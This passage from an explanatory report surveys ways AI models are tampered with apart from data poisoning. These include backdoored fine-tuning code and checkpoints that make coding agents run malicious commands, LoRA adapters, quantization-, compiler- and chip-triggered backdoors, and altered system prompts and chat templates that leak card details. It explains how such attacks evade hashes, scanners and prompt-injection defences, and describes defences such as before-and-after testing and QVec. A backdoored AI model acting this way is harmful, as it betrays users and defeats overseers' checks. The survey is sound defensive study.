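An auditor who read the stored dataset would find nothing wrong, because the harmful examples are never written to disk. But processing them takes extra time and memory, which leaves traces while training runs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed recording the sequence of calculations in untampered training and checking later runs against it. Here too, detection depends on a reference copy, in this case a trusted version of the code.

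*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) applies the idea to language models. Companies often fine-tune on their own computers to keep confidential records away from suppliers, but many still run code that came with a downloaded model. In this attack, that code searches the records for secrets such as passwords during fine-tuning and trains the model to reveal them when a trigger appears. Earlier attacks of this sort needed altered starting weights or some advance knowledge of the secrets, but this one works without either.

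Such an attacker would have to get code into a package that developers trust. The LiteLLM compromises of 2026 show that this is realistic, although those intruders wanted passwords and did not tamper with training.

### The order of the examples

The order of the training examples affects the resulting model, because each update starts from the weights the previous one produced. Training code normally shuffles the examples, and most developers treat their order as unimportant.

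Training a model on the same examples in a different order can produce a different model. Consider a model with a single weight, currently at 5, where one example moves the weight halfway to 0 and another moves it halfway to 10. If the example that moves it towards 0 comes first, the weight goes to 2.5 and then to 6.25. In the opposite order, it goes to 7.5 and then to 3.75. Real adjustments are far smaller, so swapping two examples makes almost no difference, but an attacker who arranges a whole training run can make thousands of small differences push the model in the same direction.

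In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues attacked training by changing the order of the data, without altering the examples or the model's architecture. A single pass through the data in an order chosen by the attacker could slow a model's learning or wipe out its progress. They also planted backdoors by choosing ordinary examples whose combined effect on the weights resembled that of poisoned ones.

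Sabotaging a model by reordering its training data is easier than subverting it, because stopping a model from learning takes much less precision than teaching it something specific. The experiments used models far smaller than today's language models, so they are weak evidence that anyone could plant a complex behaviour in a current model by reordering alone.

The check takes little work if the company logged the seed, the starting number that determines how a computer shuffles the data. An auditor can use the seed to regenerate the order and compare it with the one the training run used. An attacker who chose the seed would pass this comparison, so the company also has to control where its seeds come from. The same problem arises with Goldwasser and colleagues' rigged random numbers.

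### The ByteDance intern

The best-known accusation that an insider tampered with training concerns ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In October 2024, after rumours spread on Chinese social media, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with training runs for a research project in its commercial technology team. According to the rumours, the interference had affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those figures seriously exaggerated and said its commercial products and large language models were unaffected.

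ByteDance's statement did not explain how the company had identified the intern. An anonymous account on GitHub, apparently from people close to the affected team, gave much more detail. It alleged that for about two months the intern had altered shared training software, including the random seeds and the code that loads data, had stopped colleagues' jobs at random, and had attended the meetings where they tried to find the fault. It cited system logs as proof. The intern reportedly denied responsibility.

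In November 2024 ByteDance sued the former intern in the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing, seeking 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages and a public apology. The court accepted the case, which is a procedural step and not a finding that the allegations are true. Public accounts of the incident come almost entirely from the accusing side.

If the anonymous account is right, the case only partly supports the view that tampering other than poisoning is easy to detect. The team quickly noticed that something was wrong because its experiments kept failing. But even with specialist knowledge and full access to its own code and computers, it then needed weeks to distinguish sabotage from ordinary bugs. IAPS leaves this type of attack out of its ranking. An attacker who wanted a backdoor would not have made the experiments fail, so the team would have had no failures to investigate.

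### Rewards and the rules behind them

The grader that scores a model's answers in reinforcement learning may be a reward model, a program that runs tests, or another AI system that follows a written document.

An accident at OpenAI shows that an error in the reward can corrupt fine-tuning even when the human ratings are honest. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues describe it in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). A programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so training reinforced the answers that people would have rated lowest. The error also reversed a penalty that normally kept the model's writing close to ordinary text, and as a result the writing stayed fluent. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, and the model soon wrote nothing else.

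Anyone who glanced at that model's output would have seen the problem. A deliberate change could be much smaller. One common training method has the model write several answers to the same question and gives each an advantage equal to its score minus the group's average:

advantage = *r* − *r̄*

Adding the same bonus to every answer has no effect, because an answer's advantage is its score minus the average, and both rise by the same amount. Suppose the bank's model writes two equally good answers about savings, and an untampered grader gives both a score of 1. The average is 1, both advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. Now suppose a tampered grader adds 0.1 to the answer that recommends a certain investment fund. The average becomes 1.05, and the advantages are +0.05 and −0.05. The model learns only to prefer the fund, because the scores differ only by the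 bonus for recommending it. The average reward in the training log rises slightly, which looks like progress.

The company could still catch the change by saving a sample of scored answers and scoring them again with a trusted copy of the grader. Even a bonus of 0.1 would show up clearly, since an unmodified automatic grader should give the same answer roughly the same score each time.

Tampering with the document that describes desired behaviour affects training indirectly, since one altered sentence can affect every score that an AI grader gives on that subject. A change in plain language is about the easiest kind of tampering to read. *Secretly Loyal AIs* points out that a concealed clause, like one in a system prompt, probably also requires an altered model that can interpret it, which gives the company a second chance to discover the tampering. Anthropic and OpenAI publish versions of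 their documents, but outsiders cannot confirm that the published text is the one used in training.

The line between these routes and data poisoning is less clear here. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own scored answers, so there is no fixed set of examples to protect. A tampered grader gives false scores to genuine answers, much as a data poisoner gives false labels to genuine photographs. The blind backdoors described above go further and create complete poisoned examples. In each case the model learns from corrupted material, and an inspector with only the finished weights may be unable to tell which route the attacker used.

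After ordinary poisoning, the company can delete the bad examples and train again, but if the grader has been tampered with, it has to repair the grader. Deleting the falsely scored answers isn't enough, because the next run will produce more. The evidence is also easier to lose, because a grader's false scores disappear unless someone saves them.

### Starting from someone else's checkpoint

Most people who fine-tune a model start with weights that someone else trained, often weights already fine-tuned for a particular job. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in *Trained to betray*, a November post on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned checkpoints and poisoned datasets can make coding agents run malicious commands. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study with Northeastern University that measured such an attack.

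In the study, the attacker fine-tunes an open model on poisoned examples and publishes it as an improved coding model, but has no control over it after that. When the agent reads something containing the trigger, such as a file in a software project, the model issues a command that the surrounding software runs automatically. The agent can also complete the user's real task, so its final reply may look normal.

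Syros and colleagues tested commands that deleted the user's files, leaked what the user typed at the command line, or gave an outsider access to the computer. They used two versions of Qwen3.5, with 4 and 9 billion weights. In open-source projects unlike the training tasks, the best-trained models carried out the attack in 84 to 95 per cent of trials. There were almost no false alarms.

Planting the backdoor made the models worse at ordinary work, which might have discouraged people from using them. The researchers then briefly trained the models with reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks. The table shows average scores out of 100 on two sets of such tasks, and the attack success rate for the command that leaks what the user types.

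| Model | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 31.0 | 42.9 | – |
| 4B, backdoored | 24.1 | 38.1 | 94.8% |
| 4B, after reinforcement learning | 35.6 | 40.9 | 96.2% |
| 9B, original | 40.9 | 54.3 | – |
| 9B, backdoored | 35.8 | 47.4 | 84.1% |
| 9B, after reinforcement learning | 36.5 | 47.3 | 83.8% |

The smaller model ended up better than the original on one test and nearly as good on the other. Syros and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning recovers most or all of the loss, but for the larger model this is true only of the tasks it finished in time. Across all tasks, it remained 4 to 7 points below the original, a gap that a careful user who ran both versions might notice.

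A malicious checkpoint would be much easier to spread if it were also a real improvement. Similarly, in *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee thought the easiest way for an insider to get a disloyal model into service would be to persuade colleagues to choose it, probably by also giving it some new capability. He proposed a formal process for promoting a model to general use, with sign-off from independent teams and a log that nobody can alter.

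The attacker in *Kerkoporta* poisons a private dataset, and the number of poisoned examples it takes suggests that only someone who runs the fine-tuning could do it. In a test with one of the commands, the attack never worked outside the training tasks when the attacker added one poisoned example or fewer for every ten clean ones. It needed one for every two to work reliably. By comparison, the 250 documents that can backdoor a model in pretraining are a tiny share of the training data. A person who publishes a checkpoint can choose any ratio, but an outsider who slips a few pages into someone else's dataset could hardly reach one this high.

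The study also points to a possible defence, which is to monitor the agent's written reasoning. This could reveal the attack even if the final reply is clean, because the models learned to mention the trigger in their reasoning before acting on it. When the researchers left such reasoning out of the poisoned examples, the attack's success rate in unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8 to 1 per cent for the smaller model and from 84.1 per cent to zero for the larger one. Syros and colleagues caution that larger models might not need the reasoning. Restricting the agent's permissions on the computer would help either way, because the command can do no more than those permissions allow.

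### When the user's own training doesn't help, or makes it worse

If a bank fine-tunes a suspect checkpoint on its own clean examples, this sometimes removes a backdoor. One pass over Belgian road signs, for example, removed a handcrafted backdoor. But in the Microsoft and Northeastern study, a short course of reinforcement learning on only 100 to 200 tasks left the attack almost intact. Longer training might have done more.

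*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion weights from scratch on poisoned text. The backdoors survived three stages of clean training like those that commercial models receive. This weakens Banerjee's suggestion that later training might remove poison from pretraining, at least for a backdoor as simple as issuing one command. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) cites research on backdoors designed to persist through several rounds of later training, as well as evidence that pruning and fine-tuning together can weaken some backdoors that neither removes alone.

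A user's harmless fine-tuning can itself activate a model's hidden behaviour. Thibaud Gloaguen and colleagues at ETH Zurich demonstrated this in *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs* (2025). While preparing the model, their attacker simulates a user's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the bad behaviour appears only after fine-tuning. The behaviours they tested were inserting unrequested advertisements, refusing reasonable requests and complying with harmful ones. The attack worked on several language models and did not depend on the user choosing a particular dataset or length of training.

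A site that hosts models, or a bank that tests one before adopting it, would miss this tampering because it would examine the model in its harmless state. The file's hash would match the publisher's, because the publisher did the tampering. The harmful behavior appears only after the user fine-tunes the model, a step the user records and has every reason to trust, so an investigator might blame the user's examples first.

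Bad behaviour after fine-tuning would not prove that anyone had tampered with the model. The experiments in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* confirm that harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training with no attacker involved. If a bank's model starts complying with harmful requests, the change may be accidental. Unrequested advertisements for one company would be far more suspicious. To distinguish an accident from tampering, the bank could fine-tune a trusted model on the same examples and see whether it changes in the same way. The more basic precaution is to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning, since customers will use the fine-tuned model.

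### Adapters and the unchanged base

The usual kind of adapter, called low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves each of the base model's tables of weights, *W*, untouched and learns two much smaller tables, *B* and *A*. When the model runs, the software computes

(*W* + *BA*)*x* = *Wx* + *BAx*

where *x* is the signal entering that part of the network. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a typical setting of 16, *B* and *A* together hold about 131,000, or 0.8 per cent as many.

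The adapter sits in its own file, and the software reads the base model's file without changing it. The base model's hash therefore does not change when someone attaches a malicious adapter, because the hash doesn't cover the adapter. Some users merge the base and the adapter into a single new file, whose hash matches no published hash. An inspector who has both original files can still repeat the merge and compare the results.

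Das (2026), a researcher at RUDRA Cybersecurity, described an extreme example at an OWASP conference in November: a 136-kilobyte add-on his team built for Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a model Cisco uses in security products. The team reported it to Cisco. At 16 bits per weight, the base model is more than 100,000 times larger. The add-on is an extra layer between two existing ones and responds only to a hidden phrase. According to Das, it passes hash comparison and every provenance check in current use. A scanner his team developed located the extra layer without error, though he acknowledges that other attacks can defeat it.

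An inspector doesn't need a trusted copy of the original model to find what an adapter changed, because the adapter is the difference between the original and altered models. But honest adapters change the model too, so the inspector still has to recognise a malicious one.

*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports good results in detecting poisoned adapters from their weights alone. For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights, the researchers used 400 harmless adapters to establish what is normal, and prepared 100 poisoned ones. Five measurements of each change to the model's attention were enough to separate the two groups cleanly. The researchers think this worked because a simple backdoor, in which one trigger produces one response, dominates such a small set of weights. A subtler behaviour might not dominate them in the same way.

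Security companies have begun to offer similar checks. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026), published on 16 November, presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoored adapters before deployment.

*LoRAScan* (2026) instead monitors the adapter while it runs. A trigger tends to produce a burst of unusually strong activity in the adapter, concentrated on a few words of the prompt. The software checks for such bursts at 5 per cent of the points where the adapter joins the base model, and rejects a suspicious prompt before the model answers. It uses points where ordinary prompts cause little variation. The defender doesn't need to guess the trigger, because the attacker, or a user who enters it by accident, will supply it. But the threshold is set at the extreme end of the scores from clean prompts, so some ordinary requests will exceed it. If it rejected one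 clean prompt in 1,000, a bank handling 50,000 requests a day would reject about 50 legitimate ones.

Attackers can also adapt to scanners that measure weights. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, built an adapter whose weight statistics stay close to those of a harmless one. The adapter also behaves properly when tested with the original base model, and makes the attacker's chosen decisions only after the user has quantized that model.

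## Is a converted model still the model that was tested?

The adapter that Li and colleagues built would pass a bank's tests because the bank would test it in one form and use it in another. Whole models are often used in a different form from the one tested too, because someone quantizes them, compiles them (translates them into faster code for a particular machine), or does both after testing. Each step slightly changes the mathematical function the model computes, although people treat it as a change only to size and speed. An attacker may be able to decide in advance what that difference will do.

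### What rounding does

Suppose a quantized format rounds each weight to the nearest 0.1. Weights of 0.14 and 0.16 become 0.1 and 0.2, so a difference of 0.02 grows to 0.1. Weights of 0.16 and 0.24 both become 0.2, so a difference of 0.08 disappears.

Changes like these can reverse a decision. For example, a model might approve a loan whenever 0.24*a* − 0.16*b* is above zero, where *a* and *b* describe the applicant. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 1.2, the score is 0.048 and the model approves the loan. After rounding, both weights are 0.2, the score is −0.04, and the model refuses it.

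In a model that nobody has tampered with, most of the rounding errors cancel out. Li and colleagues cite research in which 4-bit quantization largely preserved models' trustworthiness, although good task scores could hide the remaining problems. Rounding does not reliably remove an ordinary backdoor. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) reports tests in which quantization either left the backdoor working or ruined the model.

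### Backdoors that appear only after quantization

A quantization-conditioned backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only after someone quantizes the model. The model behaves well at full precision, meaning with its original weights.

The attack is possible because many weights round to the same value. With steps of 0.1, every weight between 0.15 and 0.25 becomes 0.2. A 16-bit weight has 65,536 possible bit patterns and a 4-bit weight has 16, so on average about 4,000 16-bit patterns round to each 4-bit value. Across billions of weights, this gives an attacker a huge number of full-precision models in which to look for one that behaves well but rounds to one that behaves badly. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, prove that two models can round to the same quantized model and still behave differently. Passing every test at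 full precision therefore doesn't guarantee that the quantized version will behave well.

Researchers demonstrated the attack on image classifiers in 2021, according to *Quantization Blindspots* (2025). Egashira and colleagues extended it to language models in 2024. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) gives figures for two of the models. Gemma-2B used the attacker's chosen keyword in 0.07 per cent of its answers at full precision and in 80 to 93 per cent after quantization, depending on the format. Its scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by less than 2 points. StarCoder-1B, which writes code, produced secure code in 49 to 80 per cent of tests before quantization and in less than 5 per cent afterwards.

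These experiments used formats that round each weight by a simple rule. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Egashira's group showed that more complex methods were also vulnerable, including those used to make many GGUF files. The attack worked on three models and nine variants of the format.

### Choosing the wrong format

An attacker who publishes a model usually doesn't know how other people will quantize it. Dardini and colleagues tested how much this matters, using two small translation models, NLLB-200 and M2M100. They trained the models to swap friend and enemy when translating military messages from English into Ukrainian, but neither model did so at full precision. When M2M100 was quantized in the format the attack was designed for, it swapped up to 85 per cent of the terms.

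The researchers then prepared the attack for an 8-bit format and quantized the models in other ways. The table shows the share of terms swapped.

| Model | 8-bit, as prepared | NF4 (4-bit) | INT4 and FP4 (4-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | 84.0% | 46.3% | 5.1% |
| M2M100 | 86.4% | 5.5% | about 6.2% |

All three 4-bit formats allow 16 values per weight but space them differently. In the earlier example, weights of 0.16 and 0.24 round to the same value with steps of 0.1 but stay different with steps of 0.08. An attack that depends on those two weights becoming equal would fail with steps of 0.08.

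The experiment has other limits. The messages came from templates, and their repetitive wording may have made the swaps easier to learn. The attack also lowered the models' full-precision scores by 5 to 6 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of translation quality, so a demanding buyer might have rejected the models.

An attacker can reduce the uncertainty by preparing for several formats at once. In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) did this with six models that act as agents, three sizes of Qwen3.5 and three of Hammer2.1, with between 1.5 and 9 billion weights. Each model learned three kinds of misbehaviour: calling a tool the attacker had chosen, inserting the attacker's text into an otherwise correct tool call, and recommending a particular travel company. The models misbehaved only when they had been quantized and a trigger was present.

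At full precision, the attack never worked. After quantization, it succeeded in 76 to 100 per cent of triggered cases, and in more than 90 per cent for 12 of the 18 combinations of model and behaviour. These figures are for whichever of three formats suited the attack best, so an average user would face somewhat lower rates. Most models remained about as good at ordinary tasks as before, but in three cases scores fell by more than a fifth.

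In a simulated banking task, a quantized agent copied account details into an outgoing transaction in all 20 attempts for each secret tested, while the same model at full precision never did.

In a small test, 87 per cent of attacks succeeded with AWQ, a method that rounds each weight separately, but even this attack never succeeded with GPTQ. GPTQ adjusts the rounding of each weight to compensate for errors in others, which disturbed the attacker's arrangement of the weights.

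An attacker using the adapter from Li and colleagues also needs little advance knowledge. They prepared it for five quantization methods, and with each one it produced the attacker's chosen decision in 48 to 100 per cent of targeted cases. At full precision it did so in at most 7.3 per cent, about the same as a harmless adapter.

### Compilers

A compiler speeds up a model by reorganising its calculations, for example by merging two steps into one. In exact arithmetic the answer would stay the same, but computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of operations can change the answer. A calculator that keeps three significant digits gives 1,000 for (1,000 + 4) + 4, but 1,010 for 1,000 + (4 + 4).

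*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could exploit these differences without tampering with the compiler. The researchers compiled six image classifiers with three widely used compilers, on an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics processor. Normally, compilation changed the models' outputs by less than a millionth. But the researchers had trained the classifiers so that, when a trigger was present, this tiny difference changed the result of a calculation inside the network, and the effect grew until it changed the answer.

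Before compilation, the trigger had no effect beyond chance, and four backdoor detectors found nothing unusual. Chen and colleagues put the attack success rate after compilation at 100 per cent, but in their detailed results, the rate is 100 per cent in 20 of the 36 combinations of model, compiler and hardware, and at least 96.6 per cent in the rest. On ordinary images, the compiled and original models agreed more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

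They also examined 100 of the most downloaded image models on Hugging Face and reported "natural triggers", which nobody had planted, in 31 of them. The researchers searched for images on which a model's two highest-scoring answers were almost tied, so that a normal compiler difference could reverse their order. They then kept the parts of each image that mattered and replaced the rest with random values. They counted the result as a trigger if compilation still changed the answer at least 80 per cent of the time. This shows that compilation can change the decisions of popular models even without tampering, but it isn't evidence that the 31 models contain backdoors. Someone would have to construct these unusual images and feed them to the model.

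Language models are vulnerable too. In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with 1 to 8 billion weights on tasks with two possible answers. Their backdoor needed both a trigger in the prompt and an optimised way of running the model. The average attack success rate was 85 per cent with a compiler, 95 per cent with 8-bit quantization, and 62 per cent with a technique that mainly changes how the computer schedules its work. When the researchers moved the models prepared for the compiler to vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, the average fell to 55 per cent, with some models keeping nearly all of the malicious behaviour and others losing it.

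### Identical weights on different chips

A model can also behave differently when the same file runs on another machine. *Weight2Shell*, published by the security company CertiK on 25 November 2026, describes a demonstration with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When the model behind the agent ran on a Mac, a harmless greeting made the agent open the calculator program, but when the model ran on an Nvidia A100, the agent only replied politely. The agent had permission to run commands in both cases, and the two weight files had the same hash.

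The difference came from extremely small numbers, which the Mac's software turned into zero and the A100 preserved. The researchers trained the model so that this difference decided whether it requested a tool. Opening a calculator is harmless, but an attacker could choose another command. Comparing hashes would not reveal the problem, because a hash doesn't cover the chip or the software that does the arithmetic.

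CertiK sells security services and demonstrated the effect on two machines, so its result shows the attack is possible but is little evidence of how reliably it would work elsewhere. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research from 2026 on hardware-triggered backdoors, but say such work mostly concerned small networks or individual inputs.

### Testing what actually runs

The most direct defence is to test the model in the form that customers will use, with the same quantization method, compiler, serving software and chip. A bank with one setup needs to test only that setup, and retest it after every change. A model's publisher has a much harder job, because five quantization methods, three compilers and two kinds of chip already make 30 combinations, and users may choose settings the publisher never considered.

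Testing the final version alone may not show whether conversion caused a mistake. Li and colleagues therefore propose giving the same questions to the model before and after quantization. For each group of questions, the tester counts the answers that were right before and wrong afterwards. If their share in any group exceeds a limit set in advance, the model fails.

The groups matter because an attack may affect only one subject. In one experiment, the altered adapter was supposed to flag requests about prohibited subjects as unsafe. After quantization, the share of these requests it passed as safe rose from 7 to 71 per cent, while a harmless adapter's share hardly changed. If 50 of a bank's 1,000 test questions concerned the targeted subject, an increase of that size would make about 32 more answers wrong. That is only 3 per cent of the whole test, which the bank might attribute to ordinary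 rounding, but more than 60 per cent of the questions on that subject.

Unlike most checks for tampering, comparing a converted model with its full-precision version doesn't require a trusted copy from someone else. The attacker had to make the full-precision model behave well, so the tester can use it as the reference.

Comparing the converted model's answers with the original's works best when an ordinary question can set off the bad behaviour, as with the adapter or the mistranslations. If the backdoor also needs a secret trigger, the two versions may give the same answers to every question the tester thinks of. Chen and colleagues' classifiers agreed on nearly all ordinary images for this reason. Liu and Yan recommend combining the comparison with a search for triggers. They found that inspecting the full-precision weights was no substitute, because the statistics they checked were almost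 the same as in a clean model.

### Repairing a converted model

A user can also try to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. The simplest method adds a little random noise to the weights before quantization, so that some of them round differently. The noise has to be large enough to stop the attack but small enough not to damage the model, and a user who can't detect the attack has no easy way to choose the amount.

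QVec, the method from Yang and colleagues, is more systematic. It measures how far quantization moves each weight, then shifts the original weight part of the way in the opposite direction and quantizes again. If quantization rounds to the nearest 0.1, it moves a weight of 0.24 down by 0.04, to 0.2. Shifting the original weight up by 30 per cent of that distance gives 0.252, which rounds to 0.3. A weight of 0.21 would move only to 0.213 and still round to 0.2. QVec therefore changes how weights close to a rounding boundary are rounded, which disrupts the arrangement the attack depends on.

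In Gemma-2B, QVec brought the share of answers containing the attacker's keyword back down to 0.07 per cent, from between 80 and 93 per cent. The repair lowered the model's MMLU score by 1 to 7 points, depending on the format. It worked less well against an attack that made the model refuse reasonable requests, where refusals in one format fell from 61 to 10 per cent.

*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) runs 50 ordinary prompts through a model before and after quantization and compares what each part of the model calculates. It then adds a small adapter that restores the original calculation where the two differ most. A full version corrects every observed difference, and a compact version corrects only the largest.

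Seo and colleagues compared ReQOR with earlier repairs on four models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights. Against three established attacks, the full version reduced the average success rate to below 4 per cent in most settings, with a worst case of about 11 per cent. Noise and QuantGuard, a method that recalculates how each weight should round, were about as effective in most settings but left the models with lower MMLU scores. QVec also suppressed the attacks but lowered the scores by 5 to 11 points.

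The methods differed much more against a newer attack, which inserts a few extreme weights to distort how the others round.

| Repair | Attack success rate | MMLU score | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 63.4 | – |
| Noise | 58.7% | 62.0 | Finding the right amount |
| QVec | 65.6% | 62.3 | One extra quantization and a short search |
| QuantGuard | 69.4% | 63.3 | 1,000 examples and a run of optimisation |
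| ReQOR, compact | 6.9% | 63.6 | 50 prompts and about 3% more memory |
| ReQOR, full | 0.3% | 64.0 | 50 prompts and about 74% more memory |

In a separate test, the full version of ReQOR increased the average size of the quantized models from 2.81 to 4.90 GiB, which cancels part of the memory saving that was the reason for quantizing. The compact version averaged 2.90 GiB. Seo and colleagues have not tested ReQOR against an attacker who knows about it, so its lead over the older repairs may not last.

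For backdoors that depend on compilers, the best repair so far is further training on trusted examples. In the seven language models, this reduced the attack's average success rate from 85 to 0.6 per cent, and no model stayed above 2 per cent. Adding noise to the input left the average at 47 per cent. Running the model at higher precision left it at 77 per cent, but the bad behaviour then also appeared in most tests of the unoptimised model, where an auditor would be more likely to see it. Chen and colleagues had less success with further training. Their attack still worked on 24, 18 and 5 per cent of triggered images in the three classifiers they retrained, compared with about 10, 10 and 1 per cent in clean ones.

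### How serious the threat is

Original developers, volunteers and users all convert models, and serving software often converts them when it loads the file. The danger depends on which of them is the attacker.

A malicious volunteer who republishes a converted model doesn't need any of these techniques. They can put an ordinary backdoor in the converted file, because its hash would differ from the original's anyway. A user with a trusted original could detect the change by repeating the conversion with the same software and settings and comparing the results, provided the method always rounds the same way. An attacker who alters the conversion software is harder to catch. Yang and colleagues mention two such attacks from 2026, which QVec does not cover.

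Quantization-conditioned backdoors are useful to someone who publishes the full-precision model and expects other people to test it and then convert it honestly. Repeating the conversion wouldn't help, because the tampering happened before it. The repairs might help, but QVec and ReQOR both need the full-precision weights, which someone who downloaded only a GGUF file doesn't have.

An outsider has to guess the conversion method but not every setting, and a few popular formats account for much of what people use. A wrong guess can still ruin or weaken the attack, as the results with GPTQ and vLLM show. Dardini and colleagues point out that someone inside an AI company or its supplier may know the exact method in advance. Such a person could also get an altered model through the company's safety tests if it ran them only at full precision.

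None of these studies identifies a real victim, and Liu and Yan say they do not claim that any public model contains such a backdoor. The attackers who published malicious GGUF files in November 2026 altered chat templates or attached malware, both of which take far less skill than building one. But the lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because tests at full precision would never reveal the behaviour.

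This is among the easier kinds of tampering to guard against for a company that runs one or two configurations, since it can rerun its existing tests on the converted model. A site like Hugging Face can't do the same for millions of models in every format its users might choose. If it tests only the uploaded weights before approving a model, it may approve a version that few of its users run.

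## Changes to prompts, templates and hosting around an intact model

An attacker can also change an assistant's behaviour without altering or converting the developer's weights. Leaving out some details, the assistant's answer is

*f*(*W*, *T*(*s*, *u*))

where *u* is the user's message, *s* is the system prompt, *T* is the chat template that combines them into one text, and *f* is the calculation that the inference software performs with the weights *W*. Anyone who rewrites *s* or *T* changes what the model reads, and therefore what it writes. A hosting company can advertise one *W* and run another. A fault in a computer's memory can corrupt the loaded copy of *W* after the software has read it from disk. In all these cases the developer's weights file stays the same, and so does its hash.

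### Grok's system prompt

The system prompt is probably the easiest part to change, because it is ordinary text and editing it requires no training. Three incidents in 2025 involved the instructions given to Grok, xAI's chatbot, which replies publicly to posts on X.

In February, users found a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI let users read the prompt and reversed the change once they pointed it out. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said an employee had added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help (Fortune, 2025). The case supports Banerjee's view that a readable clause favouring one person is hard to keep secret, at least when outsiders can see the prompt.

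The May incident was much more conspicuous. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Users who asked about baseball, video games or the name of a streaming service got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show and got a reply on the same subject, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025).

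The replies continued for several hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI did not explain them until late the next day. It said the change had bypassed its review process, and promised to add checks on prompt changes, set up a 24-hour monitoring team, and publish Grok's prompts on GitHub. It did not name the person responsible.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account that a software update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July accidentally restored old instructions. Grok then began posting antisemitic remarks and praising Hitler. xAI noticed the next morning and disabled the chatbot after the update had been live for 16 hours.

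xAI's first statement, quoted by CBS News, talked about improving the model's training. The company later tested the instructions to find out which ones had caused the behaviour. It blamed lines that told Grok not to fear offending "politically correct" people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI then removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt.

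These incidents show that a few lines of text can badly distort a widely used model, but they provide little evidence of how soon anyone would notice careful tampering. In May and July the effects were broad, and Grok posts in public, so thousands of people could see that something was wrong. Golbeck thought that whoever made the May change had made a mistake that caused the response to appear far more often than intended.

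Suppose a bank's assistant talks to each customer privately, and an altered prompt affects one conversation in 10,000. If the assistant has 50,000 conversations a day and one affected customer in 100 complains, the bank would get about one complaint every 20 days, and each would look like an isolated mistake.

### Chat templates

The chat template runs every time a model answers, but few users read it. An attacker can republish a popular model with an altered template and untouched weights. The altered template works like the original until a trigger appears in the conversation, and then adds a hidden instruction that takes precedence over the operator's own.

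*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, a February 2026 study from Pillar Security and Fujitsu, tested this on 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion weights. In one experiment, the hidden instruction told the models to answer factual questions wrongly but plausibly. With the trigger present, average accuracy fell from 90 to 15 per cent. When the researchers used only the trigger or only the altered template, accuracy changed by less than 2 percentage points on average.

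In another experiment, the instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker. The models did so in 90 per cent of triggered answers when the address was visible, 81 per cent when it was hidden in the formatting, and 67 per cent when it was encoded. None did so without the trigger.

The attack does not depend on particular inference software. The researchers ran three of the models on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, and success rates differed by less than 5 per cent on average. All four programs apply the template before the model runs, so the model receives the same altered text.

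The consequences are worse when the model controls an agent. In four triggered trials, a shopping agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as normal. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, the hidden instruction succeeded in 61 per cent of triggered cases with Mistral-8B and 69 per cent with GPT-OSS-20B. It succeeded in only 19 per cent with Qwen3-8B, mostly because the model focused on the user's task or reached its reasoning limit before finishing.

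Defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, gave little protection. They check or mark off users' messages and outside documents, but this instruction comes from the template. On a second benchmark, one defence reduced the attack's success rate with Mistral-8B from 83 to 36 per cent, but the agent then failed all its legitimate tasks.

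The researchers also uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face. Its scanners flagged none of them, because an altered template is plain text that uses only normal template features. The researchers removed the models and informed Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes software for running models. Neither had committed to a fix when the paper came out. Attackers used altered templates on Hugging Face in the November 2026 campaign described earlier.

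A user can find the change by comparing the template line by line with the developer's official version. This is far easier than looking for a backdoor in billions of weights, which is consistent with IAPS's view that most tampering other than poisoning is fairly easy to detect. But honest companies also edit templates, for example to add safety rules, so a difference doesn't prove tampering. The researchers think such comparisons would raise too many false alarms on a large site. They suggest scanning for the typical structure of a template backdoor instead, though a skilled attacker could disguise it.

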